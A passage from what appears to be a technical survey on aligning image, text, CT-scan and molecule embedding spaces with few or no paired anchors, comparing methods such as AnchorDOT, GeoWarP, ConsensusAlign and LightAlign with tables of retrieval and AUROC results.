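The cross-language experiment by Moschella and colleagues also avoids the problem with labels. Their classifier, trained only on English reviews, labelled Spanish reviews with an F-score of 78.5 percent. The Wikipedia anchors contained no ratings, so the labels could not have created the correspondence between the two languages. But telling good reviews from bad ones can depend on a single direction, so the result shows that 768 anchors aligned this direction fairly well. It doesn't show how well they aligned the rest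 of the space.

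## Experiments that align images with captions from few pairs

An image encoder turns photographs into embeddings and a text encoder does the same for sentences, so the two have no inputs in common. Every anchor is therefore an image paired with a caption that somebody had to write or collect. By contrast, two word-embedding spaces both come from text, and in most stitching experiments both networks process the same inputs. Image and text spaces also match less closely than the spaces in those cases, because captions leave out so much. Schnaus and colleagues found that image and text spaces match better on broad clusters than on which items are neighbours within a cluster.

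The number of image-caption pairs needed for alignment has fallen from hundreds of millions in 2021 to a few hundred in 2026, and some combinations of encoders need none. Unpaired images and captions replaced many of the pairs, and additional encoders have recently replaced more.

### Looking up the captions of similar images

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images. LiT (2022) started with a pretrained image encoder and trained only the text encoder, in one version on 10 million pairs. *ASIF* (Norelli, Fumero and colleagues, 2022) connected two pretrained encoders without training either one further, using 1.6 million captioned images from the web.

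ASIF relies on similar images tending to have similar captions. To choose a caption for a new photograph, it lists the photograph's similarities to all 1.6 million images, sets all but the 800 highest values to zero, and raises those to the eighth power so that the closest images count most. It does the same for each candidate caption, comparing it with the 1.6 million images' captions, and picks the candidate whose list agrees best with the photograph's. These lists are relative representations with most entries set to zero.

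The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The task is to match each photograph to the caption for its category, such as "a photo of a dog", and random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1 percent.

| Model | Image-caption pairs | ImageNet accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 68.6 |
| CLIP | 15 million | 31.3 |
| LiT | 10 million | 66.9 |
| ASIF, image encoder trained with labels | 1.6 million | 60.9 |
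| ASIF, image encoder trained without labels | 1.6 million | 53.0 |

The label-trained encoder had already learned ImageNet's categories, so the 53.0 percent is better evidence of what the pairs contributed. With only the first 10,000 pairs, ASIF reached 18 percent. ASIF needs many pairs because it classifies each photograph using the anchors closest to it, so the collection must contain something similar to any photograph it might be given. A fitted map can also handle items far from any anchor.

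### Matching all unpaired items at once

Kordes and Dorent use 500 anchors or fewer. Their method, AnchorDOT, has three steps:

1. Describe every image and every caption by its relative representation, the list of its similarities to the anchors.
2. Match all unpaired images with all unpaired captions in a single calculation.
3. Train two small encoders, one for images and one for captions, to reproduce the matches.

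The first step includes a correction for repetitive anchors. If 100 of the 500 anchors show people outdoors, an image's list contains nearly the same similarity 100 times, and this one subject dominates every comparison. Let the rows of A be the vectors of the N anchors, and let M = AᵀA/N. AnchorDOT describes an item x by

A M^(−γ/2) x,

where γ = 0 gives the plain similarities. With many anchors, a direction with variance s then has a weight proportional to s^(2−γ). Plain similarities turn a fourfold difference in variance into a sixteenfold one, while γ = 1 leaves it fourfold. To choose γ, Kordes and Dorent hid a tenth of the anchors and checked how highly the method ranked their true partners. In the run they list, this gave 0.75 for both photo collections.

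The second step uses optimal transport. The cost Cᵢⱼ of matching image i with caption j is 1 minus the similarity of their descriptions. The calculation finds the shares πᵢⱼ that minimise

Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼCᵢⱼ − εH(π),

where the entropy H(π) is larger when the shares are more spread out, and ε sets how much this counts. Every image must have the same total share, and so must every caption.

Suppose image 1 has a similarity of 0.9 to caption A and 0.8 to caption B, while image 2 has 0.8 to A and 0.3 to B. A nearest-neighbour search gives both images caption A. If each caption can go to only one image, the highest total similarity comes from giving B to image 1 and A to image 2, which totals 1.6, compared with 1.2 for the reverse. Optimal transport also maximises total similarity but allows fractional matches, so an ambiguous image can divide its share among several captions.

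The third step trains the small encoders, each made up of a normalisation and one linear layer. Training adjusts them until an image's similarities to the captions match its shares, and also uses the anchors as exact pairs. The encoders can then process new images and captions without the anchors or another transport calculation.

### Results with 500 anchors

The tests used two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and COCO. The unpaired pool held about 29,000 items for Flickr30k and 80,000 for COCO, and no unpaired image had its own caption in the pool. The table gives percent recall for finding the right caption among 400, averaged over five runs.

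| Method | Flickr30k, recall at 1 | Flickr30k, recall at 10 | COCO, recall at 1 | COCO, recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIF | 10.35 | 42.45 | 15.15 | 69.95 |
| Small encoders, anchors only | 22.05 | 60.45 | 14.60 | 54.95 |
| SOTAlign | 35.60 | 76.20 | 30.50 | 84.50 |
| AnchorDOT | 36.55 | 79.25 | 29.05 | 85.35 |

The second row gives results for the same small encoders as AnchorDOT, trained on the 500 anchors alone. Adding unpaired data multiplied recall at 1 by 1.6 to 2.0, depending on the collection and the direction of the search. SOTAlign, which Simon Roschmann and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026, also uses unpaired data. It fits a linear map to the anchors and then trains a network on the unpaired items to stay consistent with that map. SOTAlign and AnchorDOT differ in recall at 1 by only a few test items, so Kordes and Dorent call the result a tie.

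Unpaired data don't help every method. SUE aligns patterns in each space's graph of neighbours. With the same anchors and the same pool, it reached a recall at 1 of only 7.80 percent on Flickr30k and 9.90 percent on COCO.

The factor of 1.6 to 2.0 may also overstate the gain over the best direct fit. Both spaces have 384 dimensions, so 500 anchors can determine an orthogonal map, but the comparison doesn't include a plain Procrustes fit. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared a Procrustes fit with SOTAlign on three other combinations of encoders. From 100 pairs upwards, the Procrustes fit had a lower FOSCTTM on all three.

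With enough anchors, the unpaired data become unnecessary. On Flickr30k, AnchorDOT and the anchors-only encoders both reached a recall at 10 of about 0.9 with roughly 8,000 anchors. With 500 anchors, the unpaired data raised recall at 10 from 0.60 to 0.79. This gain required a large pool of unpaired items, as recall at 10 was about 0.63 with 100 items and 0.80 with 30,000.

Kordes and Dorent also varied the share of unpaired images whose matching captions were in the pool, from none to all. Recall at 10 hardly changed, so the method doesn't depend on hidden pairs among the unpaired items. Those items seem to help by providing information about how images and captions are distributed.

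Equal shares also removed most of the hubs. Kordes and Dorent counted how often each candidate appeared among the ten best matches of the test items and computed the skewness of these counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and rises when a few candidates appear very often.

| Matching rule | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.40 | 1.52 |
| Inverted softmax | 1.68 | 2.18 |
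| CSLS | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| Optimal transport | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Optimal transport equalises the shares of both the candidates and the queries. The inverted softmax equalises only the candidates' shares, and it made the hubs worse when matching text to images.

### Starting from clusters

Three methods that use no pairs did little better than chance on these encoders, and Kordes and Dorent conclude that some anchors are necessary to align them. Other encoders can be aligned without any. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models trained on different kinds of data arrange their embeddings more similarly as they grow. Schnaus and colleagues used this similarity to align images and captions with a method called GeoWarP.

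GeoWarP first draws 10,000 images and 10,000 captions and sorts each set into 30 clusters. It then pairs the clusters so that the similarities among the image clusters agree as well as possible with those among the caption clusters. It repeats this 30 times and derives a first map from the average. It then refines this map in 100 rounds of self-learning with one-to-one matches, using new samples of the same size in each round.

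Known pairs, if there are any, enter both stages. In the first, they join the cluster centres as points whose partners are already fixed, which favours pairing clusters that have similar relations to the anchors. In the second, the Procrustes fit uses the matrix

XᵀTY + (b/p) X̂ᵀŶ.

The rows of X and Y are the sampled images and captions, T contains the guessed matches, X̂ and Ŷ contain the p known pairs, and b is the sample size of 10,000. The factor b/p gives the known pairs the same total weight as the guessed ones, so with ten known pairs, each counts as much as 1,000 guesses. The known pairs therefore affect every round directly, unlike the seeds in the 25-pair word-translation experiments.

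Schnaus and colleagues compared GeoWarP with seven other methods on COCO, using the image encoder DINOv2-B and text features from the language model Qwen3-8B. With up to 20 pairs, its FOSCTTM was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best alternative. The advantage shrank to a factor of 3.2 at 100 pairs, and at 1,000 the Procrustes fit was nearly as good. The other methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's result with no pairs, except SUE, which never matched it.

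These results suggest that the methods without pairs may have failed on the smaller encoders partly because of how they searched for a match. One of the three failed methods, Gromov-Wasserstein matching, compares the distances within each space. When Schnaus and colleagues used it to find a first map between DINOv2-B and Qwen3-8B, the FOSCTTM was 0.32 or 0.43, depending on the starting point. Matching clusters instead gave 0.08 on the same embeddings.

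### Additional encoders in place of anchors

GeoWarP is much less reliable on other encoders. Yin and colleagues ran it without pairs five times on each of the 21 combinations of seven image encoders and three text encoders. They counted a run as a failure if its FOSCTTM was above 0.05, and 68 of the 105 runs failed.

Success depended on how similar the two spaces were. A common measure of this is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among a set of items in one space with those among their partners in the other. A perfect match has a CKA of 1. DINOv2-B had an average CKA of 0.67 with the text encoders and a FOSCTTM of 0.03, while iBOT-B, an older image encoder, had an average CKA of 0.49 and a FOSCTTM of 0.42. Computing CKA requires pairs, so it can't predict success when there are none.

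The failures had two causes. Like self-learning on words, GeoWarP maximises the total similarity between matched items. Yin and colleagues compared the map it found in each run with a nearly correct one. In 44 of 48 runs with a FOSCTTM between 0.05 and 0.3, the nearly correct map had the higher total, so the search had missed a better solution and a better starting point could help. In 15 of 17 runs with a FOSCTTM above 0.3, the nearly correct map had the lower total. A wrong map fit the unpaired data better in those runs, so a better starting point would not be enough.

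Their method, ConsensusAlign, changes the spaces before the search begins. Any number of image encoders can process the same images, so every image is a free anchor between them, and the same is true of captions and text encoders. ConsensusAlign joins the vectors from all seven image encoders into one long vector per image and keeps the 768 strongest principal components. It does the same for the captions, then runs GeoWarP once between the two pooled spaces. The map from image encoder v to text encoder t is

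W = Q C Rᵀ.

Q is a Procrustes fit from v into the image pool, R is a Procrustes fit from t into the caption pool, and C is the map between the pools. About 41,000 images determine Q and about as many captions determine R, but neither fit uses image-caption pairs.

None of the 105 runs failed, and the average FOSCTTM fell from 0.146 to 0.010. The pooled spaces had a CKA of 0.73, higher than that of any of the 21 original combinations. Pooling plausibly reduces the peculiarities of individual encoders, but adding encoders does not always help. A pool of eleven image encoders, two of them poorly matched to the rest, had a FOSCTTM of 0.203. Giving less weight to encoders that were inconsistent with the others lowered it to 0.011. ConsensusAlign failed on radiology images and on molecules, though AnchorDOT had some success with molecules, as the next section describes.

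### From one pair to a thousand

Yin and colleagues also added known pairs. The table gives the FOSCTTM on COCO for an easy combination of encoders, a harder one and the hardest. Each value is an average over three runs, except GeoWarP's result without pairs on the easy combination, which is an average over five.

| Encoders and method | No pairs | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
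| DINOv2-B and Qwen3-8B, Procrustes fit | – | 0.429 | 0.133 | 0.0160 | 0.0045 |
| DINOv2-B and Qwen3-8B, GeoWarP | 0.014 | 0.0151 | 0.0065 | 0.0049 | 0.0040 |
| DINOv2-B and Qwen3-8B, ConsensusAlign | 0.0079 | 0.0060 | 0.0046 | 0.0043 | 0.0037 |
| DINOv3-7B and MPNet, Procrustes fit | – | 0.432 | 0.201 | 0.0270 | 0.0052 |
| DINOv3-7B and MPNet, GeoWarP | 0.138 | 0.192 | 0.0265 | 0.0074 | 0.0048 |
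| DINOv3-7B and MPNet, ConsensusAlign | 0.0097 | 0.0072 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 | 0.0037 |
| iBOT-B and MPNet, Procrustes fit | – | 0.474 | 0.288 | 0.0661 | 0.0193 |
| iBOT-B and MPNet, GeoWarP | 0.454 | 0.404 | 0.179 | 0.0446 | 0.0227 |
| iBOT-B and MPNet, ConsensusAlign | 0.0198 | 0.0175 | 0.0147 | 0.0140 | 0.0116 |

One pair made little difference to GeoWarP because it determines the map in only one direction, however much weight it has. Ten pairs were enough for the search to succeed with DINOv3-7B, while iBOT-B needed about 100. With 1,000 pairs, a plain Procrustes fit did slightly better than GeoWarP for iBOT-B. This could be because iBOT-B's unpaired data favour a wrong map, since GeoWarP still gives guessed pairs half the weight in every round.

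On the easy combination, ConsensusAlign reached 0.0079 without any pairs, between the Procrustes fits from 200 pairs (0.0098) and 500 pairs (0.0059). On the hardest combination, ConsensusAlign with ten pairs did better than all four rivals did with 1,000, which were the two in the table as well as SOTAlign (0.0433) and STRUCTURE (0.0218).

The ten pairs mainly made the results more consistent between runs. Over all 21 combinations, they lowered ConsensusAlign's average FOSCTTM from 0.0099 to 0.0058 and its standard deviation between runs from 0.0040 to 0.0002. Using 100 pairs lowered the average only slightly further, to 0.0056. A few pairs apparently lead every run to about the same solution, and adding more then helps little until there are many.

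Additional encoders don't reduce the number of anchors that direct fitting needs. When Yin and colleagues fitted the map between the pools using only ten known pairs, the FOSCTTM on the easy combination was 0.229, worse than the 0.133 without pooling. Pooling helps by making the search through unpaired data succeed.

A few pairs are also useful for checking the result, since a wrong map can have a high total similarity. A map no better than chance would have an average FOSCTTM of about 0.5 over ten held-out pairs, with a standard error of 0.09, so ten pairs are enough to tell it from a good map.

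### What the required number depends on

For images and captions, the number of pairs required depends mostly on how similar the two spaces are and how much unpaired data the search can use. COCO provided about 41,000 images and as many captions. Without pairs, ConsensusAlign failed on two smaller collections, DCI and DOCCI, with FOSCTTM values of 0.36 and 0.31. It succeeded, with a value of 0.024, when Yin and colleagues merged these two with a third collection, but it had also succeeded on the third alone.

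Whether a few pairs suffice also depends on how precise the matching must be. Even ConsensusAlign's best result with ten pairs, a FOSCTTM of 0.0046, leaves about 190 wrong captions ranked ahead of the right one. The next table compares the top-1 accuracy, in percent, of ConsensusAlign without pairs and a Procrustes fit from all 41,391 available COCO pairs, averaged over twelve combinations of encoders.

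| Task | No pairs | 41,391 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten broad categories (STL-10) | 85.0 | 88.2 |
| 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 12.1 | 19.3 |
| A correct caption among 5,000 (Flickr30k) | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| Ten types of land in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 23.6 | 27.3 |

Pairs help a lot with finding a particular caption but hardly at all with sorting photographs into broad categories. Even 41,391 COCO pairs helped little on satellite images, probably because COCO consists of everyday photographs. Norelli and colleagues had a similar problem with ASIF, which scored 29.4 percent on the same satellite images with 1.6 million web pairs. Adding 100 captioned satellite images raised this to 82.2 percent. The images show only ten types of land, so those pairs worked much like labelled examples, about ten for each type.

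## Experiments that align scientific and medical data with text

Pairs are especially hard to obtain for scientific data, because describing a CT scan or a molecule takes an expert. Alignment without pairs would be most useful for such data, but it has failed on scans, X-rays and molecules, even with methods that succeed on photographs. However, alignment using a few hundred pairs has recognised findings in CT scans slightly better than a model trained on the scans and reports of about 20,000 patients.

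In all these experiments, the text describes the same scan or molecule that the other model takes as input. The results therefore show how well a map can translate scientific data into text, but not whether a model trained only on scientific data represents any information about the people who produced that data.

### Strong correlations that unpaired methods miss

Sun and colleagues ran GeoWarP without pairs on five datasets: COCO and Flickr30k, which contain photographs; Clotho, which contains captioned sound recordings; and IU X-ray and CT-RATE, which contain chest X-rays and chest CT scans with radiologists' reports. On CT-RATE, all 56 combinations of a scan encoder and a text model stayed at chance, with a FOSCTTM between 0.440 and 0.536.

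Sun and colleagues reproduced the earlier success on COCO, with a FOSCTTM of 0.012, using the same features as the original study. When they used four encoder combinations of their own choosing and fewer images, the average rose to 0.43, and the best result was 0.29. The contrast between photographs and scans is therefore real, but less sharp than the difference between 0.012 and 0.5.

Sample size explains part of the difference. GeoWarP had fewer than 1,000 CT scans and the same number of reports. Cutting the original COCO features down to the size of the CT training set raised the FOSCTTM from 0.012 to 0.166, which is much worse but still far better than chance.

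The failure on CT is surprising because the scans and reports share a lot of information. Their strongest shared direction has a canonical correlation of 0.87, and for all 15 scan encoders, the features of scans and reports were significantly more similar when correctly paired than when shuffled. GeoWarP did not pick up this shared information because the shared directions make up so little of each space.

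### Variance share

Canonical correlations ignore how much the items vary along a direction. Sun and colleagues therefore also measured the variance share, the fraction of a space's total variance that lies in the shared subspace:

η = Σᵢ |Uᵀ(xᵢ − x̄)|² / Σᵢ |xᵢ − x̄|².

Here xᵢ is the embedding of scan i, x̄ is the mean embedding, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the shared directions. The team found these directions by canonical correlation analysis on paired data, so computing η requires pairs. The share was between 0.5 and 10.5 percent on CT, between 2 and 3.5 percent on chest X-rays, and between 19 and 45 percent on COCO.

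The shared directions also account for a fraction η of the average squared distance between two random scans, because that average is twice the sum of the variances in all directions. With η = 0.08, 92 percent of the average squared distance comes from variation outside the shared directions.

This misleads GeoWarP, which maximises the average dot product between matched items. In Sun and colleagues' final combination, the shared directions accounted for 8 percent of the variance in the scans and 7 percent in the reports. With vectors of length 1, matching these directions perfectly can add at most √(0.08 × 0.07), or about 0.07, to the average dot product. Matching the remaining directions with each other can add up to √(0.92 × 0.93), or about 0.92, even though they are unrelated. Meaningless matches can therefore add up to twelve times as much as the correct one.

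### Stretching and shrinking the shared directions

A low variance share might merely accompany some other cause of failure. To test this, Sun and colleagues changed the share while leaving the correlations almost untouched. They replaced each embedding x with

x + (β − 1)UUᵀ(x − x̄),

which multiplies the shared part by β and leaves the rest alone. This is an invertible linear map, so it cannot change the canonical correlations. The variance share becomes β²η/(β²η + 1 − η). With β = 8, a share of 0.05 rises to 0.77. The team then rescaled every vector to length 1, which changed the correlations slightly, by at most 0.059.

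The table gives the average FOSCTTM over combinations of encoders, with the best combination in brackets.

| Dataset | Variance share | FOSCTTM, original | FOSCTTM, shared directions stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.19–0.45 | 0.43 (0.29) | – |
| Flickr30k | 0.15–0.38 | 0.49 (0.46) | 0.23 (0.07) |
| Clotho | 0.05–0.28 | 0.48 (0.28) | 0.28 (0.07) |
| IU X-ray | 0.02–0.035 | 0.49 (0.45) | 0.39 (0.33) |
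| CT-RATE | 0.005–0.105 | 0.49 (0.44) | 0.32 (0.30) |

Stretching improved alignment in all 23 combinations tested. The last column includes a correction for mirrored maps. This correction used true pairs on every dataset except CT-RATE, for which the column covers only three combinations.

Shrinking the shared directions had the opposite effect. On the COCO combination that had aligned best, the team reduced them to a quarter of their size, which would lower a 0.45 share of the variance to about 0.05. The FOSCTTM rose from 0.293 to 0.488, although the top correlation only fell from 0.94 to 0.93. Shrinking random directions with the same total variance raised the FOSCTTM to only 0.395. But on the sound recordings, shrinking random directions did as much harm as shrinking the shared ones, so the stretching experiments are the stronger evidence.

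A large share does not guarantee a precise alignment. The team varied β from 1/4 to 32 and corrected any mirrored maps. All 51 results with a share below 0.05 were at chance, and 102 of 105 with a share above 0.5 were better than chance. But the best FOSCTTM on CT was 0.27, compared with 0.02 on COCO.

Stretching also requires paired data to align a new dataset. The team used the scans and reports of 2,024 patients to find the shared directions. Methods that reshape a space without pairs did not help, because shared directions can't be distinguished from others within one space. Rescaling the features to vary equally in all directions left CT alignment near chance and ruined COCO alignment when the team kept 64 or more dimensions.

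### Mirrored maps

Even after stretching, GeoWarP often found the right directions but reversed them. In one CT combination, its map captured between 69 and 77 percent of the shared subspace in all five runs, up from about 4 percent, but three of the five maps were mirrored. Along the strongest shared direction, mapped scans and their reports correlated at about +0.7 in the correct runs and between −0.71 and −0.77 in the mirrored ones.

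A mirrored map can be worse than a random one. Sun and colleagues scored maps by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a medical finding gets a higher score for that finding than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The two correct maps scored 0.67 and 0.69, while the three mirrored ones scored between 0.30 and 0.33 because they tended to rate ill patients as healthy and vice versa.

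As in the plane example, skewed data can reveal a mirrored map. Suppose three patients have almost nothing wrong and one is very ill, so their scans and reports both lie at −1, −1, −1 and 3 along a shared direction. The correct map puts every scan on a report, while the mirrored map puts the scans at 1, 1, 1 and −3, where there are no reports. The best one-to-one matching under the mirrored map then pairs the very ill patient's scan with a healthy patient's report, and a healthy patient's scan with the very ill patient's report.

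Comparing distances reveals the error, because under the correct map the distance between any two scans equals the distance between their matched reports. Under the mirrored map, this fails for four of the six pairs of patients. In each of those pairs, either the scans are 4 apart and their matched reports coincide, or the reverse. The Gromov–Wasserstein loss is the average squared difference between the scan distances and the matched report distances. Sun and colleagues computed it for all 1,024 ways of choosing signs for the ten leading directions and kept the choice with the lowest loss.

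In the CT combination they finally chose, all three stretched runs were mirrored, and this correction raised the average AUROC from 0.35 to 0.69. To check that skewness was responsible, they reversed the scan and report features of a random half of the patients, which makes the data symmetric. The method then corrected only one of three mirrored maps, compared with all four before, though these numbers are small. On other data, the correction fixed all three mirrored maps for chest X-rays, but only one of 12 for sounds and none of three for Flickr30k.

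A few pairs would be a simpler way to choose the sign. If positions along a direction correlate at 0.7 and are roughly Gaussian, the sum of the products of scan and report positions over ten random pairs has the right sign more than 99 percent of the time. Finding the directions is harder than choosing their signs. Without stretching, even the best choice of signs left the FOSCTTM between 0.39 and 0.47 on every dataset except COCO.

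### Recognising findings in CT scans

With pairs, Sun and colleagues did not need to search at all. Their method, LightAlign, fits a map directly:

1. Embed each scan with VoxelFM, a network trained on CT scans without reports, and each report with the language model Qwen3.5-9B.
2. Fit a ridge regression from scan vectors to report vectors on the available pairs.
3. For each of 18 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, train a classifier on report vectors alone, with labels taken from the reports.
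4. Map a new scan into the report space and apply the classifiers.

The classifiers are trained without scans, so they can only work if the map transfers the relevant information. The table gives the average AUROC, and the row without pairs uses GeoWarP. RAD-ChestCT comes from another hospital, and the team applied the CT-RATE map and classifiers to it unchanged. The CheXpert results are for chest X-rays and use a separate map and five findings.

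| Pairs | CT-RATE | RAD-ChestCT | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.502 |
| 50 | 0.687 | 0.610 | – |
| 100 | 0.727 | 0.636 | – |
| 200 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.717 |
| 400 | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.750 |
| 1,600 | 0.809 | 0.705 | 0.815 |
| 5,994 | 0.824 | 0.724 | – |
| 19,858 | – | – | 0.862 |
| 124,769 | – | – | 0.876 |

CT-CLIP, with both encoders trained on the scans and reports of about 20,000 patients, scores 0.733 on CT-RATE and 0.629 on RAD-ChestCT. LightAlign scored higher with 200 pairs on CT-RATE and 100 on RAD-ChestCT. On X-rays, LightAlign scored lower on CheXpert, even with all 124,769 pairs, than models trained on a much larger collection of X-rays and reports, which score between 0.889 and 0.923.

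The comparison with CT-CLIP also depends on the method used to detect findings. CT-CLIP compares a scan with two sentences, one stating that a finding is present and one that it is absent. When LightAlign used such sentences instead of classifiers, it needed 800 pairs to match CT-CLIP. CT-CLIP's score fell to 0.682 when it used classifiers trained on reports.

Much of the performance is due to the scan encoder, VoxelFM. Across 15 scan encoders and eight text models, the choice of scan encoder explained 99 percent of the variation in AUROC and the choice of text model less than 1 percent. With 100 pairs and sentence prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.541 for the weakest scan encoder to 0.698 for VoxelFM. The number of pairs required therefore depends heavily on how well the scan encoder already represents disease.

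A pilot study can help choose the encoder. Sun and colleagues used 200 pairs to estimate the strength of each encoder's shared directions and picked the encoder with the highest total. Over 50 repetitions, the chosen encoder's AUROC at 1,600 pairs was on average only 0.004 below the best.

Aligning the scans with text worked only slightly better than training classifiers directly on the same scans, using labels from their reports. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.698 with 100 scans, 0.735 with 200 and 0.806 with 1,600. Alignment scored 0.029 higher with 100 pairs and only 0.003 higher with 1,600. Its main advantage is that one map works for any finding that someone can define in text.

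Recognising findings is also much easier than matching each scan to its own report. In a related combination of encoders, a map fitted on all the training pairs still had a FOSCTTM of about 0.29, meaning that, on average, about 580 of the 2,024 wrong reports lay closer to a mapped scan than the correct report did.

### Why 50 pairs help below the detection threshold

The AUROC was already 0.643 with 25 pairs, even though the detection threshold for the strongest shared direction was 145. The method, the task and the findings themselves probably all help explain this.

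The threshold applies to CCA, which picks out chance correlations when pairs are few. Ridge regression combines evidence from all the pairs and damps the directions in which the scans vary little. The two methods' AUROCs on CT-RATE differ greatly, although each method here used the same features, pairs and report classifiers.

| Method | 100 pairs | 400 pairs | 1,600 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0.549 | 0.610 | 0.681 |
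| GeoWarP with known pairs | 0.607 | 0.650 | 0.666 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.632 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| SOTAlign | 0.644 | 0.670 | 0.702 |
| Ridge regression | 0.727 | 0.782 | 0.809 |

At 100 pairs, using sentence prompts instead of classifiers raised CCA to 0.637 and the Procrustes fit to 0.662, both still well below ridge regression. GeoWarP and SOTAlign also used unpaired data, which had helped on photographs but did not bring them up to the level of ridge regression here. This is consistent with the low variance share, because unpaired data mostly describe variation that the other space lacks. An orthogonal map has a similar problem because it preserves the size of the irrelevant variation, which a regression can shrink.

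A rough direction is also enough to rank patients better than chance. Suppose that ill and healthy patients differ by 1.5 standard deviations along one direction in a 64-dimensional space, and that we estimate this direction by subtracting the average of 25 healthy patients from the average of 25 ill ones. Because of sampling error, the estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.55 to the true direction. Scoring new patients along it still gives an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.86 along the true direction. Using 200 patients instead of 50 to estimate the direction raises the AUROC to about 0.80.

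The findings in CT-RATE are easier still because they tend to occur together, so a map that captures only how ill a patient is overall will rank patients fairly well for most of the 18 findings. To remove this effect, Sun and colleagues compared patients only with others who had a similar number of findings and reports of similar length. This lowered the AUROC of a closely related combination with 100 pairs from 0.727 to 0.618, and from 0.707 to 0.531 with sentence prompts. A map learned from a few dozen pairs therefore seems to capture mainly general illness. More pairs are needed to tell the findings apart, and the adjusted score rose to 0.696 with 1,600 pairs.

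### Anatomical measurements in place of pairs

Sun and colleagues also made anchors for the CT scans without any true scan-report pairs. A program that outlines organs measured four quantities in each scan: the fluid around the lungs, the fluid around the heart, the number of lung nodules and the size of the heart relative to the lungs. The text model scored each report for the four corresponding findings. The team then matched scans with other patients' reports that had similar values, and fitted a ridge regression on these artificial pairs.

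With VoxelFM and sentence prompts, the map built from four known correspondences between measurements and words had an AUROC of 0.671, nearly as high as the 0.698 obtained with 100 scans matched to their reports. Random pairs gave 0.430. The alignment was still coarse, with a FOSCTTM of about 0.40. The method also requires knowing in advance which volume in the scan corresponds to which phrase in a report, so it replaces paired items with knowledge of what a few measurements mean.

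### Molecules and their descriptions

ChEBI-20 pairs molecules with short descriptions of their chemical class and properties. Kordes and Dorent used it to test AnchorDOT, which represents each item by its similarities to the anchors and matches all unpaired items at once. The molecule encoder, MoLFormer-XL, takes as input a string of characters that encodes a molecule's atoms and bonds. The comparison of methods used 500 anchors. With 400 test pairs, random guessing gives a recall at 1 of 0.25 percent.

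| Method | Molecule to text, recall at 1 | Molecule to text, recall at 10 | Text to molecule, recall at 1 | Text to molecule, recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | 0.20 | 2.55 | 0.65 | 4.40 |
| SUE | 3.25 | 25.05 | 3.35 | 26.10 |
| ASIF | 8.40 | 40.90 | 14.55 | 49.40 |
| Small encoders, anchors only | 16.10 | 48.20 | 15.10 | 47.05 |
| SOTAlign | 20.30 | 60.60 | 20.30 | 62.20 |
| AnchorDOT | 22.10 | 63.25 | 22.05 | 63.70 |

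Adding the unpaired data multiplied recall at 1 by 1.4 to 1.5, a somewhat smaller gain than on photographs. CSA, which applies CCA to the pairs alone, performed near chance, probably because the two spaces together have more dimensions than the 500 pairs available.

Yin and colleagues tried to align molecules with text descriptions using ConsensusAlign and no anchors. They used five molecule encoders and four text encoders, with 50,000 molecules and the descriptions of 50,000 others. The method failed for all 20 combinations of encoders, although it had succeeded in every run on COCO with less unpaired data. It also failed on ROCOv2, a collection of radiology images with captions.

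A good map did exist in both cases. The table compares an orthogonal map fitted on true pairs (26,407 for the molecules) with the maps found without pairs. The objective is the average similarity between matched items.

| Map | Molecules, FOSCTTM | Molecules, objective | Radiology, FOSCTTM | Radiology, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoWarP, no pairs | 0.510 | 0.521 | 0.466 | 0.456 |
| ConsensusAlign, no pairs | 0.484 | 0.455 | 0.513 | 0.406 |
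| Orthogonal map from true pairs | 0.056 | 0.272 | 0.146 | 0.361 |

A more thorough search would not help on either dataset, because the best map has the lowest objective, as in most of GeoWarP's worst failures on COCO. The low variance share of CT scans would produce the same pattern, but Yin and colleagues did not measure it for the molecules.

They also started the search from the map fitted on true pairs. After five rounds of guessing matches and refitting, the objective had risen from 0.271 to 0.471, but the average FOSCTTM had worsened from 0.056 to 0.188. The map got worse for all 20 combinations. In the pooled spaces, the FOSCTTM rose from 0.020 to 0.107. On COCO, the same test raised it only from 0.001 to 0.003.

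In word translation, 25 anchor pairs were enough to start a search that could then continue without them, because the unpaired words kept the map accurate. On molecules, even an initial alignment based on 26,407 pairs does not last once the search relies on its own guesses. Anchors for molecules would have to keep influencing the map throughout the search, as they do in AnchorDOT, where every comparison uses them.

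Yin and colleagues also could not recognise a correct map for molecules without pairs. Their check measures how often a map's matches agree with those of maps fitted separately for other encoders. It separated good maps from bad ones well on COCO. On molecules, it rightly gave no support to the failed maps, but it also gave none to the map fitted from true pairs, because all the comparison maps had failed too.

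## How wrong anchors and mismatched spaces affect the result

Anchors can give an inaccurate map if a dictionary lists a wrong translation, a caption describes its image only loosely, or all the anchors come from one topic. Even perfect anchors cannot give an accurate map if the two spaces have different shapes. More anchors reduce the effect of random errors, but only partly make up for a difference in shape. They do not help with errors that all push the map the same way, or with directions that the new anchors still miss.

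### Why random errors partly cancel

The Procrustes fit uses the anchors only through the cross-covariance M, the sum of yxᵀ over all anchors, where x is the source vector and y its partner. Suppose that one space is the other rotated by R, and that a fraction w of the n anchors have a randomly chosen partner. A correct pair contributes Rxxᵀ. In a wrong pair, y has nothing to do with x, so the average contribution is the mean of y times the mean of x, which is zero after centring. The expected cross-covariance is therefore

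E[M] = (1 − w) n R C,

where C is the covariance of the source vectors. C only stretches the space along perpendicular axes, and the fit drops all stretching, so the fitted map is still R. On average, the wrong pairs shrink the singular values without turning the map. Without centring, they would also pull the map towards sending one mean onto the other.

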